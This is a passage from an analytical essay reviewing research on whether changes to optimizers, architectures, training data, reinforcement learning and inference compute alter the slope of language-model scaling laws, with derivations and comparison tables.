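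A study of much smaller models suggests how much this could matter. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a change to Muon's weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. Her models had 1.9 to 15 million active parameters and used about 3 × 10^15 to 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP. At the smallest size, the change gave a gain of 1.52 times when both versions shared settings. The gain fell to 1.03 times after she tuned each version separately.

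Tuning also reversed the trend. From the smallest models to the largest, the advantage shrank by about 30% at shared settings but grew by about 40% after tuning, so an untuned experiment would have suggested that the benefit fades with scale. Xin also found that using settings predicted from the two smaller sizes lost up to 40% of the tuned advantage at the largest size. The trend rests on three model sizes, and she repeated the runs only at the smallest, so it is better evidence about the danger of poor tuning than about the method.

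Other comparisons differ on whether Muon's advantage lasts. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon gets worse as models grow but that a variant called D-Muon performs consistently. Two other optimizers, MARS and AdEMAMix, performed best at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues think their results favour Muon more because they used larger batches (more text per training step) and tuned learning rates more thoroughly.

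*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) estimates that AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a loss of 2.635, and 2.01 times as much as a modified Muon. Both estimates are for a single loss, so they don't show whether the advantage grows or shrinks as loss falls.

Muon's advantage did persist in much larger models of a different type. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps at all four sizes tested, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step takes longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

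*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) likewise found AdamW ahead of Muon on small language models when measured by training time, because Muon's extra calculations took more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues say good implementations can reduce this overhead to under 10%, so the overhead may be mostly an engineering problem.

A lower loss after pretraining, the main stage of training, may not last either. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, took models pretrained with Muon or AdamW and fine-tuned them by training them further on a narrower task. With enough pretraining text, the AdamW models performed better after fine-tuning. Larger models reached this reversal with fewer tokens per parameter, so Muon's advantage in loss could disappear when developers have the most compute.

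### Multi-query and sparse attention

Sanderson and colleagues tested changes to attention, the part of a Transformer that uses information from earlier tokens. Multi-query attention shares some calculations to save memory, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. The researchers expected both changes to help mainly at large scale. They trained models with about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each.

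| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 times | 0.93 times |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 times | 0.96 times |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 times | 1.42 times |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 times | 1.35 times |

The first two changes wasted compute in the smaller model and nearly broke even in the larger one, as the researchers expected. But the gains from layer normalisation and rotary encoding both fell noticeably, even though the researchers classify these changes as equally useful at all scales. With two sizes only about a factor of two apart, we can't tell whether either trend continues.

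The results for the larger model also contradict each other. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the unmodified model. A method that ends with a lower loss after the same number of steps must have reached the unmodified model's final loss earlier, so its gain should be above one, but the reported gain is 0.96. The results for multi-query attention have the same problem. If the reported losses are correct, both changes already helped at 110 million parameters.

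Sanderson and colleagues also estimated gains from earlier papers. They used the original translation experiments, in which the Transformer matched older models with 20 to 50 times less compute, on budgets of roughly 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' fits give a gain of about 77 times at 2017 budgets. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that one comes from translation and the other from much smaller language models.

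### How quickly each gain grows

The studies report their results in different ways, but most can be converted into the factor by which the compute-equivalent gain changes when compute rises tenfold. A factor of 1 means that the innovation shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope.

| Change | Study | Compute in the experiments (FLOP) | Change in gain per tenfold compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
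| LSTM to Transformer, text | Gundlach and colleagues | about 10^16 to 10^17 | 1.9 times |
| LSTM to Transformer, speech | Droppo and Elibol | up to 300,000 training steps | 1.4 times |
| Older to modern Transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | about 10^16 to 10^17 | 1.1 times |
| Dense to mixture of experts | Krajewski and colleagues | 3 × 10^17 to 7 × 10^19 | 1.15 times |
| Dense to mixture of experts | Tian and colleagues | 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 | roughly 1.3 times |
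| AdamW to the best alternatives | Wen and colleagues | 2 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^21 | roughly 0.9 times |

The largest changes in slope come from the Transformer, which Kaplan's group was already using when it published its scaling laws in 2020. Experiments suggest much smaller changes from methods adopted since then. If the efficiency gain from a mixture of experts grows 1.3 times with each tenfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.093 would rise to about 0.105. If the gain grows 1.15 times, the exponent would rise to about 0.099.

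## How much of the slope comes from the data?

Most changes to architectures and optimizers since 2020 have barely altered the exponent. Several theories suggest this is because the exponent depends mainly on the data, in particular on how quickly useful patterns become rarer. Better data has saved developers a lot of compute, but there is little evidence that it makes the curve steeper for language models, and filtering out bad text seems to help less as compute grows.

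### The geometry of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) explained the exponent with geometry in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel. Realistic images occupy only a small part of this space, called the data manifold, because they vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The manifold's dimension, d, is the number of independent ways the images vary.

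A model predicts best close to examples it has seen, so it improves as the gaps between examples shrink. Halving the gaps takes twice as many examples in one dimension and 2^d times as many in d dimensions, which is about 1,000 times as many when d is 10. If the model predicts along a straight line between neighboring examples, its error is proportional to the square of the gap, and its loss, the squared error, is proportional to the fourth power. Halving the gaps therefore cuts the loss 16-fold, so the loss falls as the number of examples to the power −4/d.

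Sharma and Kaplan made this argument for model size, because extra parameters let a model divide the manifold into smaller pieces. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended it to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. When they trained networks on artificial data with a known number of dimensions, d, the exponents closely matched 4/d. The match was less clear on standard image collections.

They also changed the images and the labels separately. Merging the 100 categories of one dataset into broader groups had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding random noise to the images of another affected it strongly. Network design still mattered somewhat, because the exponent rose with network width up to a point.

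For language, nobody knows the dimension of the data, d, in advance. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 for model size would imply that d is about 12, and Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53. Much of that difference comes from whether the fit subtracts the irreducible loss, so the implied dimension is very uncertain.

Bahri and colleagues reached a similar result for linear models by splitting the data into independent patterns and ranking them by the share of the variation each explains. Suppose the i-th pattern's share is proportional to i^−(1+α), and D examples are enough to learn roughly the first D patterns. The unlearned patterns then produce a loss proportional to D^−α, so the exponent depends on how quickly the shares shrink down the ranking.

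### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied a similar idea to skills. They assumed that predicting text requires many separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. If we rank the skills from most to least common, the k-th skill is needed with a frequency of

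p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Let the average loss be a on text whose skill the model has learned and b on text whose skill it lacks. A model that has learned the n most common skills then has a loss of

L = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of text that needs a missing skill. It adds up a long tail of terms proportional to k^−(α+1), so it is roughly proportional to n^−α. The loss above the floor a is therefore a power law in the number of skills learned, even though each skill is learned all at once.

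If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α. For data, suppose that a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill. A training set of D examples contains D·p_k examples of skill k, so the rarest skill the model can learn is the one with D·p_n = 100. That makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

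The exponent for compute follows from these two exponents. A well-balanced model has just enough parameters and just enough data for the same n skills. Compute is proportional to N·D, and therefore to n^(α+2), so the loss falls as C^(−α/(α+2)). With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 for model size, the theory gives 0.25 for data and 0.145 for compute. Hoffmann's fitted values are 0.28 and 0.154, which is fairly close for a theory with one free number.

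In this model, most efficiency gains only shift the curve. A method that halves the parameters or examples needed for every skill changes the constants but not α. A method changes the slope only if it reduces the parameters or examples needed for rare skills by a larger factor than for common ones.

Michaud and colleagues assumed that rarer skills take proportionally more training steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes an alternative "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another and each takes equally long. If the skills have the same frequencies in both models and α is 0.4, the loss in the Domino model falls as the number of steps to the power 0.4 instead of 0.29. By the same reasoning as before, the exponent for compute rises from 0.167 to 0.2, and the compute-equivalent gain grows by a factor of about 1.5 with every tenfold increase in compute.

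Evidence that real language models work this way is weak. Michaud and colleagues confirmed their theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, which networks learned abruptly and roughly in order of frequency. For language, they took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parameters. Group size fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.24, while the measured scaling exponent of 0.083 implies −1.083. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with their theory but also with −1.34, the value that Hoffmann's exponent implies. The test therefore can't distinguish between very different slopes. On most tokens, loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which could mean that those tokens draw on many skills or that skills aren't discrete.

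### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated an exponent from the training text without fitting it to any scaling curve. Their theory covers the case where data is the only limit. They reasoned in three steps:

- Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and the strength of the relation falls with their distance n as n^−β. In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any relation weaker than about 1/√P. The longest distance a model can learn to use is therefore proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
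- Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. The remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^−γ.
- Putting these together, the reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the measured values of γ (0.325) and β (0.88) give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions were consistent with the learning curves of small Transformers. These models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, so it's unclear whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

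The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail at this and so have worse exponents. They suggest that many deep architectures share the same exponent and differ only in their constants, which would explain why changes within the Transformer mostly shift the curve. The theory might also explain why LSTMs have a flatter curve, if they are poor at using distant text. The group doesn't regard the exponent as a hard limit, because convolutional networks learn faster than Transformers on some artificial languages.

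*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives scaling from the statistics of language. It starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. From this it derives how vocabulary grows with text length, and then how the loss scales.

### Learning methods that change the exponent

The learning method has a larger role in other theories. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) compares networks that keep their initial internal features with networks that adapt them during training. In the paper's simplified model, β measures how easy a task is for the initial features. With fixed features, the loss falls with training time t as t^−β. If β is below 1, adapting the features raises the exponent to 2β/(1 + β), so a β of 0.25 gives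 0.4. The exponent nearly doubles for very hard tasks and stays the same for easy ones.

Bordelon and colleagues think real datasets are usually of the hard kind. But ordinary neural networks already adapt their features, so this result helps explain their advantage over older methods and doesn't imply that the exponent will rise again.

The optimizer might also change the slope. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) trained only the last layer of small artificial networks and measured how the loss fell with model size. On data meant to resemble language, the exponent was 0.12 for plain gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. Plain gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first and the weak ones slowly, while methods like Muon learn strong and weak patterns at more similar speeds.

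Part of this difference probably comes from stopping training after 2,000 steps. The trainable part of the network is linear, so the slower methods should eventually reach much the same solution. Ramani and Jain also acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why Muon's advantage shrinks in larger language models, as Wen and colleagues found.

*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified model. Momentum carries part of each parameter update into the next, and adjusting it to the size of the model gives a better exponent than SGD's. Adam has about the same exponent as SGD in this simplified model, as Gundlach and colleagues found with real text.

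*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) challenges the idea that the slope comes from the data by deriving power laws from the optimizer and the softmax, the step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, with no power law in the data. It predicts a data-scaling exponent of one-third, which lies within the range of 0.28 to 0.37 from fits to Hoffmann's experiments. This agreement is suggestive at best, since the theory describes a single softmax layer.

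### Choosing the most informative examples

If the exponent depends on the data, developers might be able to improve it by training on better examples. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed how this could work, arguing that power laws are so shallow because most new examples repeat what a model has already learned.

"Beyond neural scaling laws" analyses a perceptron, a simple one-layer network, that learns to sort points into two classes. With randomly chosen examples, its error follows a power law, falling in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If it trains only on the hardest examples, those nearest the boundary between the classes, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. This requires keeping a smaller fraction of the examples as the pool grows. If the fraction is fixed, the error eventually returns to the power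 law.

The exponential improvement also requires a nearly perfect ranking of examples by difficulty. Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples with a second perceptron and varied the angle between its boundary and the true one. At an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brought no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit was 46%. Once pruning reached the limit, the error followed a power law again.

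Image classifiers trained on pruned data improved faster than the power law predicts over the range tested. On ImageNet, though, most ways of ranking images worked poorly, and the researchers could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, even with the best ones. The best existing rankings also took a lot of compute, although the researchers found one that needed less and did about as well.

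Later work was less encouraging. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) found that methods that score each example separately generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, the range where a better scaling law would have to appear. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat compared four situations in theory and simulation. Keeping only hard examples helped when data was plentiful and labels were reliable. Using all the data worked best in the other three situations, where data was scarce, labels were unreliable, or both.

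They use this to explain conflicting results on AIME, a mathematics competition. Other researchers' language model scored 56.7% after fine-tuning on 1,000 problems selected from a set of 59,000, compared with 53.3% after fine-tuning on the whole set. But on the hardest AIME questions, another group's scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Careful selection seems to work best for refining skills that a model mostly has already.

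### Filtering text at larger budgets

Developers of language models usually filter web text heavily before training. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argued that the strictness of the filter should depend on the compute budget. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested training with no filter.

They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters to it. The strictest kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as often as was useful. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version.

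When Mohri and colleagues added extra web pages with the words in random order, large models (330 million parameters) eventually did better in most cases than they did without those pages. One possible reason is that a shuffled page still shows which words belong to the same topic.

With larger samples, it took more compute before training on unfiltered text gave better results than training on filtered text. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 10 billion tokens, using one of the filters, and extrapolated to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens. They predict that unfiltered text will give better results at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Because that much compute is so far off and the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in text, developers have good reason to keep filtering for now.

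If the prediction is right, the compute-equivalent gain from filtering falls to one at about 10^30 FLOP and below one after that. This fits Sutton's description of human knowledge that helps a system early and then holds it back. The gain falls because the filtered text is limited, and a model that has trained many times on the best 13% of the web has little left to learn from it. With an unlimited supply of good text, the gain might not shrink.

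### Why loss can't compare models trained on different text

Gains from better data are harder to measure than gains from better architectures, because loss depends on the test text. If each model is tested on text like its own training data, the one with the more predictable text has an advantage. A model trained on children's stories could have a lower loss than one trained on scientific papers and still know much less.

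Even when two models are tested on the same text, the comparison favours the one whose training data more closely resembles that text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relation between models' losses on different texts changed greatly with the training data but hardly at all with the architecture. Loss can therefore be used to compare architectures trained on the same data, but if the training data differs, the models' ranking may change with the test text.

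The 22,000-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain is also based on loss, so it may miss much of the benefit of better data. One of Gundlach's co-authors stressed, in the comments below an essay by Beren Millidge, that the team's results concern loss and don't explain improvements in capability more broadly.

### Better data against better model designs

In an experiment published in September 2026, Patel and Han avoided comparing losses. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

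Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and text at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, looking for the best model size at each budget. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions, and calculated how much less compute the newer versions needed for the same score.

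| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Better model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

The gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from recipes at 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han also ran every combination of recipe and text once at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. The sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and a fixed effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent.

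The savings in compute combine less neatly. Multiplying the two gains would give about 44 times, but the joint rate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 times over six years. Noise may explain some of the shortfall. Scores may also rise faster with compute for some combinations than for others, which would be a change of slope. Patel and Han leave the question of which gains depend on scale to larger experiments.

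They list many other limits. They tuned mainly the learning rate, and choosing different recipes or text could have changed the results considerably. Different data would probably have done better on coding or problem-solving benchmarks. They didn't test synthetic data or expert-written material, and most of their collections were different selections from Common Crawl. The Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because little of its specialist text helps with OLMES. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger budgets.

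The balance between data and recipes could also differ in frontier models. Patel and Han think model research mainly made very large training runs possible, for example by preventing instability and saving memory. These benefits hardly show up in small experiments. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text, and the results of Mohri and colleagues support this.

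Millidge had proposed almost the same experiment in his essay and bet that most of the gain would come from data. He argues that what forecasters call algorithmic progress is largely "data progress". His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he describes as practically identical to Meta's Llama 2 in architecture and training setup but vastly better on benchmarks. He attributes the difference to more data and to synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. He suspects that Llama 2 still contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008.

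Patel and Han's results support Millidge at small scale, although they didn't test the targeted data he considers most important.

### Compute hidden in the training data

Synthetic data often comes from a stronger model, which raises the same counting problem as DistilBERT. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them. At six operations per parameter per token, training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text with the teacher takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 17 times as much. If the teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens, its own training took another 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

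Many students can share the cost of the teacher's training, but leaving it out entirely makes sense only for measuring catch-up progress.

Distillation can also distort the slope. Developers often distil the small models in a family and train the largest one directly. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, where k is 0.168, a model with 100 times the compute of a smaller one should score 0.77 units higher. If distillation helps the smaller model as much as ten times the compute would, the difference shrinks to 0.39 units and k appears to be 0.084. Someone who didn't know about the distillation would conclude that extra compute had become half as useful.

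## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning change the slope?

Since 2024, developers have used large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and inference (running the finished model), as well as for pretraining. In RL, a model makes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths question or a programming task, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The trained model then reasons at length before it answers, which takes more inference compute. Performance now depends on pretraining, RL and inference compute and has a slope against each, so a curve against pretraining compute describes a model only if the other two stay fixed.

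Reinforcement learning steepens the curve of performance against pretraining compute if well-pretrained models gain more from it than weaker ones. Experiments from 2026 suggest that they do, at least among small models. The best-known estimate of the gain from reasoning, about tenfold, can't show whether the slope changes, because it covers a narrow range of models and leaves out the extra inference compute.

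### Better-pretrained models gain more from RL

RL reinforces successful attempts, so it needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model succeeds on average once in 20 tries, it has a 56% chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, that chance is 0.16%. Forethought considers it likely, though unproven, that RL works very poorly below a certain scale for this reason.

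Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested the link between the two stages with chess, where they could afford to vary both. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on artificial reasoning made up of possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Over 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of RL compute:

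score = R + s · log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

R is the score at a reference RL budget, C_ref, and s is the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always had a higher R (the rank correlation reached 0.99 at 10^20 FLOP). The slope s rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84) and more weakly with model size.

Since s depends on pretraining, a well-pretrained model's lead over a less-pretrained one widens as both get more RL. The curve of final score against pretraining compute therefore gets steeper. The share of compute best spent on RL also rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematical text, using versions pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

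Part of this steepening may come from how the researchers scored the models. A success rate must stay between 0 and 1, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve that rises fastest in the middle. A weak model starts near zero, where the curve is flat, so it appears to learn slowly. The researchers saw the opposite effect on easy puzzles, where strong models had little room left to improve and their measured slopes shrank.

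Work on larger models suggests that the effect fades. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The failure rate fell as a power of RL compute, and the exponent depended on model size N:

exponent = K / (1 + N₀/N)

A model of size N₀ has half the maximum exponent, K, and a model nine times that size has 90% of it. In practice, the exponent rose with size, but much more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal RL compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one at first because each of its training steps used less compute. The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

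### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the largest public study of RL scaling, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). They described each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the rise. If B is 2, the model has made a tenth of the gain at a third of C_mid and nine-tenths at three times C_mid.

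Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. They also changed one part of the training method at a time to see which parameter it affected:

| Design choice | Main effect |
| --- | --- |
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
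| More problems per training step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Reasoning up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Generating new attempts while training continues | Better efficiency, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of normalising rewards | Little effect on the ceiling |

The larger model, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of its RL compute. That comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain each model.

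The compute-equivalent gain is undefined for scores between two methods' ceilings, just as it is for losses between two floors. Even with equal ceilings, the gain can vary with compute. After combining the best choices into one recipe, Khatri and colleagues undid them one by one. Most of the ceilings barely moved, but going back to the older loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the two versions had the same midpoint, the one with the older loss function would need 1.16 times as much compute to reach 90% of the possible gain and 1.36 times as much to reach 99%.

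Short runs make it hard to tell whether there is a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Shen and colleagues used a straight line because most of their runs were too short to locate a ceiling. Even Khatri's group checked its predictions over only a two- to threefold increase in compute.

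Researchers are also still working out how best to divide an RL compute budget, a question Hoffmann and colleagues addressed for pretraining. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the budget, then levels off. Khatri and colleagues found that trading attempts per problem against the number of problems made little difference at moderate batch sizes. Until researchers agree on the best division, some apparent changes in slope may just reflect poorly divided budgets.

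### What the tenfold gain leaves out

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have matched the gains from the first reasoning models. They fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its probable reasoning counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Their central estimate across several benchmarks and models was about ten times, with a range from one to 100.

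The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute, but the models also produced far more text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute the gain roughly equally to reasoning training and longer thinking, or about threefold each in a tenfold gain. Some of the gain they attribute to training probably also comes from longer answers, since the newer model produces more text even without extended thinking.

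A made-up example shows how much the omission matters. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10^25 FLOP, uses 1,000 tokens to answer each question. After RL that adds 10% to its training compute, it scores higher but uses 30,000 tokens per question. A model without RL could reach the same score with 10^26 FLOP of training and 1,000 tokens per question. If model size grows with the square root of compute, that model would have about 316 billion parameters.

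At two operations per parameter per token, each answer takes 6 × 10^15 FLOP from the reasoning model and 6.3 × 10^14 from the larger one. The gain depends on how many answers we count:

| Answers included | Total for the reasoning model (FLOP) | Total for the larger model (FLOP) | Gain from reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (training only) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 9.1 times |
| 1 billion | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.9 times |
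| 10 billion | 7.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.5 times |
| 100 billion | 6.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.27 times |

The two models perform equally well in every row. They use the same total compute after about 17 billion answers, which a service answering a billion questions a day would reach in under three weeks. For a researcher who needs a few thousand hard proofs, the reasoning model uses far less total compute.

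A developer who knows how a model will be used can plan for this before training it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for the number of attempts, k, to Hoffmann's formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^γ

Here L is how often the model fails to produce a correct answer in k attempts. Smaller models can make more attempts with the same inference compute, so a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten for every one from a 70-billion-parameter model. Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models and found that, when planning for repeated attempts, developers should train much smaller models on far more text per parameter than Hoffmann's 20 tokens. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters. The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on having some way to recognise the correct one.

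This formula keeps the exponents for model size and data fixed. Inference compute changes which model is best to train, but the formula can't show whether extra attempts help large models more than small ones.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning both need large increases in compute to improve performance. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its scores on the AIME mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points per tenfold increase.

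RL compute therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases as inference compute to deliver the same improvement. Ord estimates that using 10,000 times as much RL compute improves performance only as much as using 100 times as much inference compute. The training curve for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, has a similar slope. Ord also cites two earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute gives the same improvement as 100 times as much training compute. Combining these with his own estimate, he calculates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one early GPT generation to the next.

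Early increases in RL compute added little to total training compute because RL started from a small base. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, a 9% increase. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart of capability against total training compute could therefore look unusually steep for a while and then flatten, even if the slope against RL compute never changed.

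Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more thinking, extra inference is often more efficient than extra RL. But RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking. The reply also questions Ord's figure of 10,000, because he read the slopes off a few points on charts for which OpenAI hasn't published absolute compute figures.

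According to the same reply, the recipe from Khatri's group had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older method, on a comparable benchmark. If OpenAI's RL slope doubled, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to about 100-fold, and RL would scale as well as inference does in Ord's charts. A better algorithm would then have changed the slope itself, although Khatri's experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3.

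Longer reasoning may not stay expensive either, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes an RL method that penalises a model for thinking too long. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its reasoning again to reach higher scores. More RL can therefore reduce the inference compute a task needs, which complicates Ord's separation of the two.

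### Why RL has no single compute-equivalent gain

For pretraining methods, researchers can plot loss against compute and calculate the gain at each budget. No one has published an equivalent function for RL on checkable tasks, partly because the result depends heavily on how success is measured. Cheng and colleagues found that RL often raised a model's success rate on a single attempt at mathematics but lowered its chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised both rates, from 3.8% to 9.9% for a single attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts.

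Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, where they trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores didn't follow a predictable curve, but Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, did. The researchers calculated the ratings from win rates, comparing agents in pairs on the same levels. In Starpilot, each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent beats the weaker one about 80% of the time. In Craftax, the best model size didn't always grow with compute, and the researchers doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

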